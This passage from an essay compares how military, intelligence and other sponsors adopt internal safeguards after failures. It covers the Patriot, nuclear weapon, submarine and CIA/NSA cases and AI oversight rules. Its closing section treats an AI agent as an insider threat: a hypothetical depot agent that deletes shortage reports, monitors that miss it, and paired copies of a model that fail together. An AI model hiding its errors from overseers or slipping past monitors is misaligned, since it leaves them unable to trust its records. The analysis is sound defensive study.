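Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why the clock error affected tracking. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are too low by the same 0.0001%, so is the interval between them, and the error is harmless. But when programmers adapted the software to counter fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a rough time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled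 and the old flaw became dangerous.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the radar drifted after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their batteries, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for so long, but they still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the battery off and on, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

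Dhahran fits the hypothesis only in part. The Army changed the software six times during the war to keep up with the Scuds, and ran an endurance test afterwards. But once officials knew about the drift, they corrected it in five days, and wartime transport caused the rest of the delay. It is also odd to call the case internal, because an enemy missile caused the deaths, even though the software fault arose without enemy action. Patriot was not unusual, since GAO described badly defined requirements and flawed testing in December 1992 as recurring problems across the Pentagon's software.

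### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait was watching for them when a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

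The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found a long list of contributing failures:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, so it was very broad. A description based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault, and the cockpit probably gave no warning of it.
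- The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising threats more than on spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the inquiry thought, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

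John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes the second shooting in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping their launchers on standby, so that officers could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

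The standby rule was an internal safeguard introduced within days of an accident. It failed because the officer either didn't know or forgot how it interacted with the automatic mode. After this second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake but left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles, though fortunately Iraq fired no more of them.

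The Patriot had done well against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of its nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. But about 41,000 coalition flights shared the sky with those nine missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The board thought the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but that the conflict in Iraq needed more operator control.

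The Patriot case provides direct evidence that focusing on one threat drew attention away from another danger. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some skills needed to keep track of other aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley had warned the Army about its reliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, to no effect. After the shootings, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

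But Hawley attributes the neglect to overconfidence after the first Gulf War, and to routine personnel practices that move operators on before they become expert. A civilian organisation could make both mistakes. Many training exercises had also shown that the identification system performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had got it fixed. It seems that an enemy-focused sponsor would want to fix a fault that lets a battery mistake a friend for an enemy.

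By 2017 the Army had added checks on decisions to fire and included similar incidents in its training. It had not lengthened the training much, and Hawley reports that the same kind of mistake still occurred in tests of new software.

### Locks and accidents on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons had to explode whenever the president ordered it and never at any other time. The second requirement covers both unauthorized use and accidents, so the two can be compared within a single sponsor. The dominant threat was a surprise Soviet attack, so from the early 1960s the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, where they could survive one.

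Coded locks on American nuclear weapons came from a worry about allies. In late 1960, members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical parts, had a solution in the permissive action link, a switch that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for NATO's nuclear weapons in June 1962, although no unauthorised explosion had occurred.

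Protection against accidents has a longer history. In August 1945 Captain William Parsons loaded the explosive charge into the Hiroshima bomb during the flight, after seeing bombers crash on take-off. For years afterwards, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core apart from its explosives until they were in flight. Sealed weapons, which were quicker to use, ended that separation in the later 1950s. By then designers had begun tests in Nevada to check that a bomb would not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosives went off at a single point, as they might in a crash.

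Three accidents tested these precautions:

- **Goldsboro, January 1961.** A B-52 broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, since a fall from an aircraft was what its sensors were built to detect. In a 1969 memo the Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.
- **Palomares, January 1966.** A B-52 collided with its tanker over Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.
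- **Thule, January 1968.** A B-52 caught fire and crashed near an American base in Greenland. The explosives in its four bombs went off, again without a nuclear explosion.

After Palomares, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end the airborne alert. According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, the military resisted, and the two sides settled on fewer flights. The flights with nuclear weapons stopped only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro. The bomber at Thule had been monitoring the radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If its bombs had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the accident for the start of a war, a danger that Sagan identified and the planners seem to have missed.

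The 1968 safety standards limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a crash or fire to one in a million. To meet them, Sandia's engineers developed a stronger design that enclosed the parts that set off the explosives in an insulated region. Electricity could enter only through a "strong link", a switch that let current through only after receiving an unlikely pattern of signals that a frayed wire would not produce. The region also contained a "weak link", a part essential for firing that would fail in a fire before the strong link did, disabling the bomb. The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, 16 years after Goldsboro.

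Older nuclear bombs stayed in use without newer safety devices. The journalist Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) follows Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who campaigned from the early 1970s to have them modified or withdrawn. Air Force officers preferred to spend the money on new weapons and worried that added safety devices would produce duds. They had some reason to worry, because a safety device in the Navy's early Polaris warheads had corroded and left many of the warheads unlikely to work. Some of the older weapons remained on alert bombers until about 1990.

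The locks preceded the modern electrical design by about 15 years, but officials had taken precautions against accidents since 1945, so the order does not show that they simply feared people more than accidents. The lock was also easier to adopt, because engineers could add a coded switch to an existing weapon, whereas they had to redesign the weapon for the new electrical system. The people officials feared were mostly insiders, meaning allies and the sponsor's own officers, rather than Soviet attackers.

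The military resisted the locks too. Strategic Air Command's bombers had none until the 1970s, and the Navy's missile submarines until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delays. The Air Force denies this. Commanders seem to have objected to any safeguard that might stop a weapon from working in time, whether it guarded against a rogue officer or an aircraft fire. That fits Sagan's view that safety competes with readiness, and it is a different bias from favouring external over internal safeguards.

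### SUBSAFE

The US submarine force is the hardest case for the hypothesis. USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class built to dive deeper and hunt Soviet submarines, sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than six months earlier.

The Navy had to reconstruct the failure from wreckage, a few garbled messages and tests on other boats. Its investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Without power, the crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Moisture froze in the air pipes and blocked them, so the submarine sank until the pressure crushed it. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first, with no large leak.

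Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that *Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the unchecked joints were substandard at the same rate, *Thresher* went to sea with about 400 bad joints.

The Navy issued interim restrictions within two months of the sinking and a full certification standard, SUBSAFE, in December 1963. The programme covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what brings it back to the surface if water gets in. For every part and repair within that scope, somebody must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a test result or a measurement. A part without this evidence counts as defective, even if it looks sound. Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering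 a Safer World* (2011), emphasises the division of authority, under which the manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot approve a technical exception unless independent engineers and a separate safety office agree. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that is not.

Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because submarines were already becoming safer. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three, or one every six years. But even that rate would have produced about ten losses in the 63 years since *Thresher*, and the fleet has not shrunk nearly enough to explain the difference. The programme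 did not prevent the loss of USS *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012.

SUBSAFE shows that fear of a powerful enemy need not prevent a sponsor from building strict and expensive internal safeguards. That fear may have strengthened the case for them, since a submarine lost to an accident can't fight. Crews and the officers who might command the submarines next also had good reason to care. But the programme fits the prediction about timing, because the Navy knew about the bad joints and acted only after 129 people had died.

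The same Navy's reactor programme does not fit that prediction. Admiral Hyman Rickover imposed strict rules on naval reactors from the 1950s, before any of them had an accident. His reasons were political as well as technical, because an accident in a harbour could have ended the programme.

The Soviet navy prepared for the same war from the other side and lost several nuclear submarines to fires and other accidents, including K-8 in 1970 and *Komsomolets* in 1989. The two navies had different budgets and shipyards, so the comparison is imperfect, but the dominant threat seems unlikely to explain why one improved so much more than the other.

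### Drone boats off California

In 2025 the dominant threat for the US Navy was China. The Pentagon wanted to quickly acquire large numbers of cheap autonomous boats that might slow an invasion of Taiwan. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California the previous month, one boat stalled because of a software fault. While officials tried to fix it, another boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed boat was towing it. The crewed boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but he was unhurt.

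Reuters' sources blamed a mixture of human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and other companies' autonomy software. Nobody suggested an attack. The Wall Street Journal later described an exercise in May 2025 in which more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and went idle, as their fail-safe required, then drifted in the open sea until other vessels towed them in. Stopping makes more sense for a depot's ordering software than for a boat, because a stopped boat obstructs every boat behind it.

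The Pentagon responded within weeks of the collision by pausing a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers. That was quick, but a pause is a weaker measure than a new standard or a test that later boats must pass. The cases also show the purpose of testing, because the failures happened in trials, where the harm was limited to two damaged hulls and someone getting soaked. A sponsor that runs more trials will have more embarrassing failures to report.

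### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

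The best-supported cause is an old database record. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the military had taken the coordinates from an old Defense Intelligence Agency entry that showed the school as part of the compound. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) cites reports that an analyst questioned the listing as early as 2019. Iran did not cause the error in the database, and a blank stock field can likewise occur without sabotage.

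Whether AI contributed is less certain. The military did use AI in the campaign, which hit 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify the most important targets. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for the mistake. The newspaper added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

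Bloomberg reported a stronger claim in September. Citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, it said investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026) relays the report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the findings because AI is one of four reported causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

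"Overreliance" could mean that software proposed the school as a target, or only that officers let software replace a check that analysts used to make by hand. In the second case, the AI may have worked as designed. Neither reading is established. According to the letter from Kaine's office, the school was on preselected lists of verified targets, so the error may well have been made before any AI ranked or sorted those targets.

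The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". If that is right, the sponsor had paid for this safeguard before the accident, and it failed because officials were in a hurry. A fear of enemies may still have contributed indirectly. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. The neighbouring compound was reportedly a naval base, so its file may have become outdated because analysts were focused on higher-priority threats.

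The Pentagon has not announced a safeguard in response to the strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Crust News, relaying Bloomberg, reported on 16 October that Hegseth's advisers would hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over details of the strike.

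More AI might be part of the remedy. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. That would be a cheap internal safeguard, but only if someone acted on the warnings, which did not happen last time.

### How long the safeguards took

| Case | Dominant threat | Failure | Safeguard that followed | Delay |
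|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | Iraqi Scuds | Clock error grew with running time | Corrected software | 1 day after the deaths, 15 days after the Israeli data |
| Patriot, Tornado, 2003 | Ballistic missiles | Software took an aircraft for a missile | Launchers on standby | Days |
| Patriot, F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missiles | False track, then automatic firing | Air Force permission to fire, then changes to training | Immediate for permission, but 11 years after Hawley's warning |
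| Nuclear locks, 1962 | Soviet attack | None: fear of unauthorised use | Coded switches on NATO weapons | About 18 months from the tour to the order |
| Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule, 1961 to 1968 | Soviet attack | Bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs | End of airborne alert, then a new electrical design | 7 and 16 years after Goldsboro |
| USS *Thresher*, 1963 | Soviet submarines | Probably flooding, then loss of power | SUBSAFE | 8 months |
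| Drone boats, 2025 | China | Software faults and human error | Paused contract | Weeks |
| Minab school, 2026 | Iran's armed forces | Outdated target record | None announced | Not known |

The delays between accident and safeguard range from a day to 16 years, but the sponsors' focus on enemies hardly varies, so something else must explain most of the difference. Cost and difficulty explain much of it. Officers can change an order in an afternoon and programmers can correct one calculation in a week, but replacing a hydrogen bomb's electrical system takes years. It may also matter who was at risk, since SUBSAFE protected the Navy's own crews, whereas a hydrogen bomb accident would mostly have killed civilians who had no say in the design.

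### Secrecy, selection and hindsight

A table of famous accidents is a poor sample. Histories rarely cover accidents that were prevented, such as when an inspector replaced a submarine joint before it failed, so safeguards bought in advance are hard to find and sponsors look more reactive than they are. The record of accidents is also incomplete. The Pentagon's public list of serious nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries, but a study Schlosser obtained counted about 1,200 weapons involved in significant incidents by early 1968, most of them minor.

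Secrecy makes the sample worse. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and the Navy began to release the bulk of its *Thresher* inquiry only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued. Britain's Ministry of Defence took 26 months to publish the report of a friendly-fire inquiry that finished in December 2003, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. The prospects for learning about failures of AI systems are no better. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the end of the reports that told outsiders about failures in testing.

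Hindsight affects the judgement of individual cases. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 shooting, on the grounds that the evidence available at the time was enough to abort the missile. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The same caution applies to Hawley's own 1992 warning and to the analyst's doubts about Minab. Large organisations receive many warnings, and the ones that came true are easy to pick out afterwards. To show neglect, a historian would need to know how many similar warnings did not come true.

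The main thing missing from the military cases is a civilian baseline. Civil aviation is a reasonable one because it has dangerous machines, public inquiries and no enemy for most of its work. It has also been slow to adopt safeguards. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, but large American airliners did not all have automatic collision warnings until the end of 1993. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 because software had acted on one faulty sensor, regulators let the type keep flying until a second crash in March 2019. The pressure on Boeing came from a commercial rival. NASA had no military enemy either when it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and the investigators recommended that it learn from the Navy's submarine programme.

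Airlines also built safeguards against attackers in response to harm. Hijackings were common by the late 1960s, but American regulators required reinforced cockpit doors only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such doors were designed to keep attackers out of the cockpit, but in March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

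## Intelligence agencies: inquiries into their own failures

The Germanwings door gave no protection because the danger was already in the cockpit. Intelligence agencies face the same kind of danger from their own staff. They exist to deal with foreign enemies, but since 2011 a presidential order has also required American agencies to watch for harm from people they have already vetted. Most agency inquiries into their own failures are secret, but two failures from the 2010s are partly public. One involved stolen hacking tools, and the other involved phone records that an agency had no right to hold.

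### The theft of the CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. They came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit responsible for the agency's cyber operations. Seven months later, the CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016 and that it was the largest data loss in the agency's history. The report put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range was so wide partly because the network kept too few records to show what had been taken.

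The unit's programmers built their tools on that network, and the task force found a long list of faults there:

- Nobody monitored what users did, and the servers had no robust audit records.
- Users shared administrators' passwords.
- Nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives.
- Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.
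- The unit had no plan for limiting the damage if its tools became public.

The unit correctly pointed out that the network met every requirement the agency had set, and the agency had certified it. The CIA had been early to secure its main office network, but it let operational units run their own systems because the units wanted speed and special functions. No single officer had the power to secure all of these systems.

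The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. The task force thought the agency might still not have known if the employee had quietly given the files to a foreign state. The finished versions of the tools were in a folder that was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got that folder.

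According to the task force, the unit had built cyber weapons "at the expense of securing their own systems". Most of the missing safeguards were protections against theft, which a sponsor worried about foreign spies should fund first, so this is not strong evidence that fear of an enemy crowds out internal safeguards. Instead, offensive work had crowded out defence against the same enemy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits this better, since finished hacking tools are easier to count than prevented thefts. The unit also lost any protection these safeguards would have given against internal failures.

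The released excerpts black out much of the agency's response. One legible recommendation is to separate the most sensitive tools, and the people who know about them, under strict need-to-know rules. The excerpts are public only because prosecutors used them as evidence against Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee whom a jury convicted of the theft in 2022. Senator Ron Wyden obtained them from the Justice Department in 2020, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. He complained to John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, that the agencies were "still lagging behind" on basic security, according to BreachExchange's *CIA cyber weapons stolen in historic breach due to 'woefully lax security'*.

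Ratcliffe now runs the CIA. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a reorganisation in which the directorate for digital work gave up offensive cyber operations to focus on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. This resembles the division of work Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, although Ratcliffe presented it as preparation for AI rather than a lesson from the leak.

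The 2017 task force urged the agency to distinguish "smart risks" from shortcuts that put it in danger. Ratcliffe, the agency's director, used the same phrase about AI in mid-2026 and said that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). That is true, but it doesn't help an officer decide which risks are smart.

### Phone records the NSA had no right to hold

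On 18 June 2018 prosecutors charged Schulte with the theft, and on 28 June the National Security Agency (NSA) said it was deleting all the phone records it had acquired since 2015 under one surveillance law (Federation of American Scientists, *June 2018 Intelligence News*, 2018).

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed it. PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions* explains that the phone companies then kept the records and the agency could query them. Queries needed a court order and returned call details, not the content of calls. They could extend two steps from a suspect, first to the numbers in contact with the suspect's phone and then to the numbers in contact with those. If a company wrongly listed a number at the first step, the agency could receive a stranger's call records at the second,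 without anyone having attacked the agency.

The NSA received some call records it was not authorised to have, which it blamed on "technical irregularities" in data from the companies (NSA, 2018). Its analysts noticed the problem several months before the agency began deleting records on 23 May. The agency couldn't separate the lawful records from the unlawful ones, so it deleted them all, nearly 700 million in total (Fox News, *NSA deleting nearly 700 million call records*). The Justice Department and the office of the director of national intelligence took part in the decision (IAPP, *NSA purges hundreds of millions of records from database*).

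The NSA said it had dealt with the root cause, but that October it again received records it should not have had, and it suspended the programme in early 2019. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, had already complained that the NSA repeatedly blamed breaches of the law on technical problems supposedly beyond its control. The complaint is reasonable, because an agency that requests records should be able to check them when they arrive. But the NSA's own staff had found the fault, and deleting three years of records in response was a significant sacrifice.

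The two cases are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. NSA analysts caught a failure that involved no adversary, while the CIA missed a theft for a year. The law probably made the NSA's fault easier to recognise because it specified which records the agency could hold. Congress had set that rule, so the case is better evidence of the effect of outside pressure than of the agency's own priorities. The NSA also did not say when the first bad records arrived, and its analysts may have overlooked them for much longer than a year.

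### Suspecting the staff

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 with an executive order, reported in Route Fifty's *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011). *Executive Order 13587* (2011), published in the Federal Register, requires every agency with a classified network to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. It also created a task force, under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write binding minimum standards. The standards followed in November 2012, according to ODNI's web page *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*.

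Under the order, agencies must combine audits and monitoring of computer users with the work of security and counterintelligence staff. The CIA's task force lists other offices that hold useful information, including medical services, human resources, the general counsel and line managers. A manager may know that an employee is angry about a lost promotion, and a server log may record a large download at midnight. Neither fact means much alone, so somebody has to see both. Poor communication between these offices at the CIA sometimes prevented anyone from doing so.

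The order excludes disclosures that whistleblower laws protect and otherwise deals mainly with the loss of secrets. An honest analyst who misreads a satellite photograph is not an insider threat in this sense, however much harm the mistake does.

Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013, seven months after the minimum standards. FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013) noted the next month that the 2011 order had received little publicity until then. Reuters later reported that the NSA had not installed its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site where Snowden worked, because the network there lacked the bandwidth. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, so some unusual access would have looked like part of his job. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded by requiring administrators to work in pairs on certain tasks.

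The CIA theft came three years after Snowden's leak, on another network that the monitoring had not reached. The task force attributed the delay in extending the monitoring to "resource choices and cultural resistance". The agency's reviews of privileged users (people with special powers over a system) had also concentrated on the main office network and left out users on operational systems.

So these agencies were slow to adopt safeguards even against theft, and they tended to act after a leak. This weakens the explanation that fear of enemies delays internal safeguards, because external safeguards arrived late too. As with military accidents, though, the record is skewed, because an agency whose insider threat programme stops a leak has good reason to keep quiet about it.

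### The rules for AI

The defence act for fiscal 2026 contains a separate set of AI provisions for the intelligence agencies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by "nation-state adversaries". Lawfare notes that the NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for this work. The section allows the centre to collaborate with others on model safety, but the guidance covers only threats from foreign states.

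*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate how well the agency's own AI performs, including how safe and trustworthy it is. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* calls for testing standards "in proportion to risk" and for a secure computing environment in which agencies can test models before buying them, but it does not require them to run such tests. Its examples of common uses are translation and recognising objects in images, where a tester can often compare the model's answers with correct ones. An agency would learn little from such comparisons about whether an agent might delete shortage reports.

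In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, approved of much of the act. It judged that seven provisions aim at the right hazards, all under the heading of AI security.

The most detailed internal rules are older and come from ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed three days before the Biden administration ended and later amended. It requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and list each model in a central registry. They must have a process for dealing with unexpected or inaccurate outputs and keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance. An agency must give 30 days' notice of a planned change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Staff must be able to reject an AI's recommendations when appropriate.

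The directive has two large gaps. Each agency decides how often to test and can waive the minimum practices itself, as long as it reports the waiver within three days. The directive also doesn't cover tests that an agency runs to decide what to buy, a gap that section 6603 partly fills.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported on 20 May, would go further on agents. It would have the intelligence director review how agents identify themselves and what they can access, including whether an agent can prove that it is not a person, how much of a user's clearance it should receive, and whether its actions can be traced to a cleared individual. The director would then consider measures such as logs, continuous monitoring and ways to reverse unauthorised actions before issuing policy.

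| Text | Hazard | Kind | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6601 | Theft or sabotage by a foreign state | External | NSA guidance, no date |
| Section 6602 | Poor or unsafe performance | Internal | Evaluation by each agency, no date |
| Section 6603 | Poor, unsafe or unlawful performance | Internal | Testing standards, no date |
| ODNI directive | Unexpected or inaccurate outputs | Internal | Response procedures and periodic audits |
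| ODNI directive | Unexpected shifts in performance | Internal | Repeated tests at intervals each agency chooses |
| ODNI directive | A model revealing secrets it has processed | Both | Classification of its outputs at the highest level of that data |
| Senate bill | Foreign exploitation of American AI | External | Three-year trial of sharing intelligence with companies |
| Senate bill | Unauthorised or unexpected actions by agents | Both | Controls the director must consider |
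| Senate bill | AI errors in choosing targets | Internal | Review of policies within 60 days and of working methods within 90 |
| Senate bill | AI causing accidental escalation with another country | Internal | Research campaign |

Internal hazards outnumber external ones here, and the act's three sections are equally vague about deadlines for both. This is better evidence against the first prediction than most of the Pentagon's rules. The agencies' work may explain it. They produce information, so a wrong answer is a failure of their mission, and they had standards for analysis long before they had language models. Privacy law also gives them a reason to examine what their own systems do.

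The directive's safeguards may have lost much of their force in June 2026. The directive requires a risk framework that incorporates the restrictions and minimum practices of President Biden's memorandum on national security AI. President Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and it is unclear how much of the framework survives. The foreign threat did not change that month, so politics explains any loss better than the agencies' threat model does.

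NSPM-11's deadline for standard test methods passed in early October, but the NSA and the intelligence director do not appear to have published any by early December. They may have met the deadline without publishing, because the White House asked for methods at "appropriate classification levels" and for publication only where appropriate. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a new task force under the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make its report due in early February 2027.

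### A model as an insider

An agency that suspects its own staff has some advantages in guarding against its own AI. It already accepts that someone with authorised access can do serious harm, and it has experience with access limits, logs and compartments. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes a similar approach to commercial models in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen wants the government to test and monitor systems it did not build and to be able to cut them off when they go wrong.

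A model is also easier to vet than a person in some ways. Testers can put it in the same invented situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a job applicant. If they have its weights, they can look for hidden faults directly, as the research teams in the TrojAI programme did.

The idea also has some political appeal, since the Banks-Gillibrand bill covers models that evade their safeguards in the same title as human spies. But much of the information that insider threat programmes rely on doesn't exist for a model, such as medical files, debts and the observations of a manager who has watched an employee grow bitter. These programmes also look for changes in behaviour, such as an employee suddenly copying files at night. If the depot agent learned in training to delete shortage reports, it would do so from its first day at work, and a monitor trained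 on the agent's own record would treat the deletions as normal.

Deterrence may not work on AI models either. Schulte's 40-year sentence for the theft and other crimes may deter other employees. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but it isn't clear that this threat would deter a model the way the threat of prison deters people.

The rule that administrators work in pairs may give much less protection when both are copies of the same model. Suppose a reviewer approves one bad deletion in 100. Two independent reviewers would both approve it about once in 10,000 cases. But a second copy with the same fault from training will tend to approve whatever the first approved, so the rate could stay close to one in 100. The second reviewer should therefore be a person or a quite different model. A faulty model can also spread damage more widely than a disloyal employee, who works at one desk,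 because copies of the model may work in every depot.

The CIA took a year to learn of a theft that a person had carried out by hand. An AI agent could alter thousands of records in a night, so a log that somebody reads the next month offers little protection. Limits on what the agent can do without approval, and a way to undo its actions, therefore matter more than they do for human staff.

Suspicion does not help with honest mistakes. A depot agent that orders fuel pumps because a stock field is blank is not disloyal, so a counterintelligence officer would have no reason to look at it. The phone records are a better precedent for that kind of failure, because NSA analysts could compare the data with a written limit without having to suspect anyone. An agency could set similar limits for an AI agent, such as never changing a report the agent did not write, and make someone responsible for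 checking them. The agency should also record where each piece of data came from. Otherwise, as the mass deletion shows, it may have to throw out good records with the bad.

Even good rules may miss the systems that need them most. The stolen tools were on a network that an operational unit, in a hurry, had built outside the central rules. Such units may well be the first to build their own AI agents. The intelligence director's office could use the directive's registry to see which models exist, but only if those units register theirs.

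## Cybersecurity companies: outages and AI security products

An intelligence agency can at least try to make its hurried units follow central rules, but speed is part of what a cybersecurity company sells, because its customers want protection against attacks that may have started that morning. Yet two of the industry's worst failures, in 2010 and 2024, involved no attacker.

### Twenty values and a twenty-first

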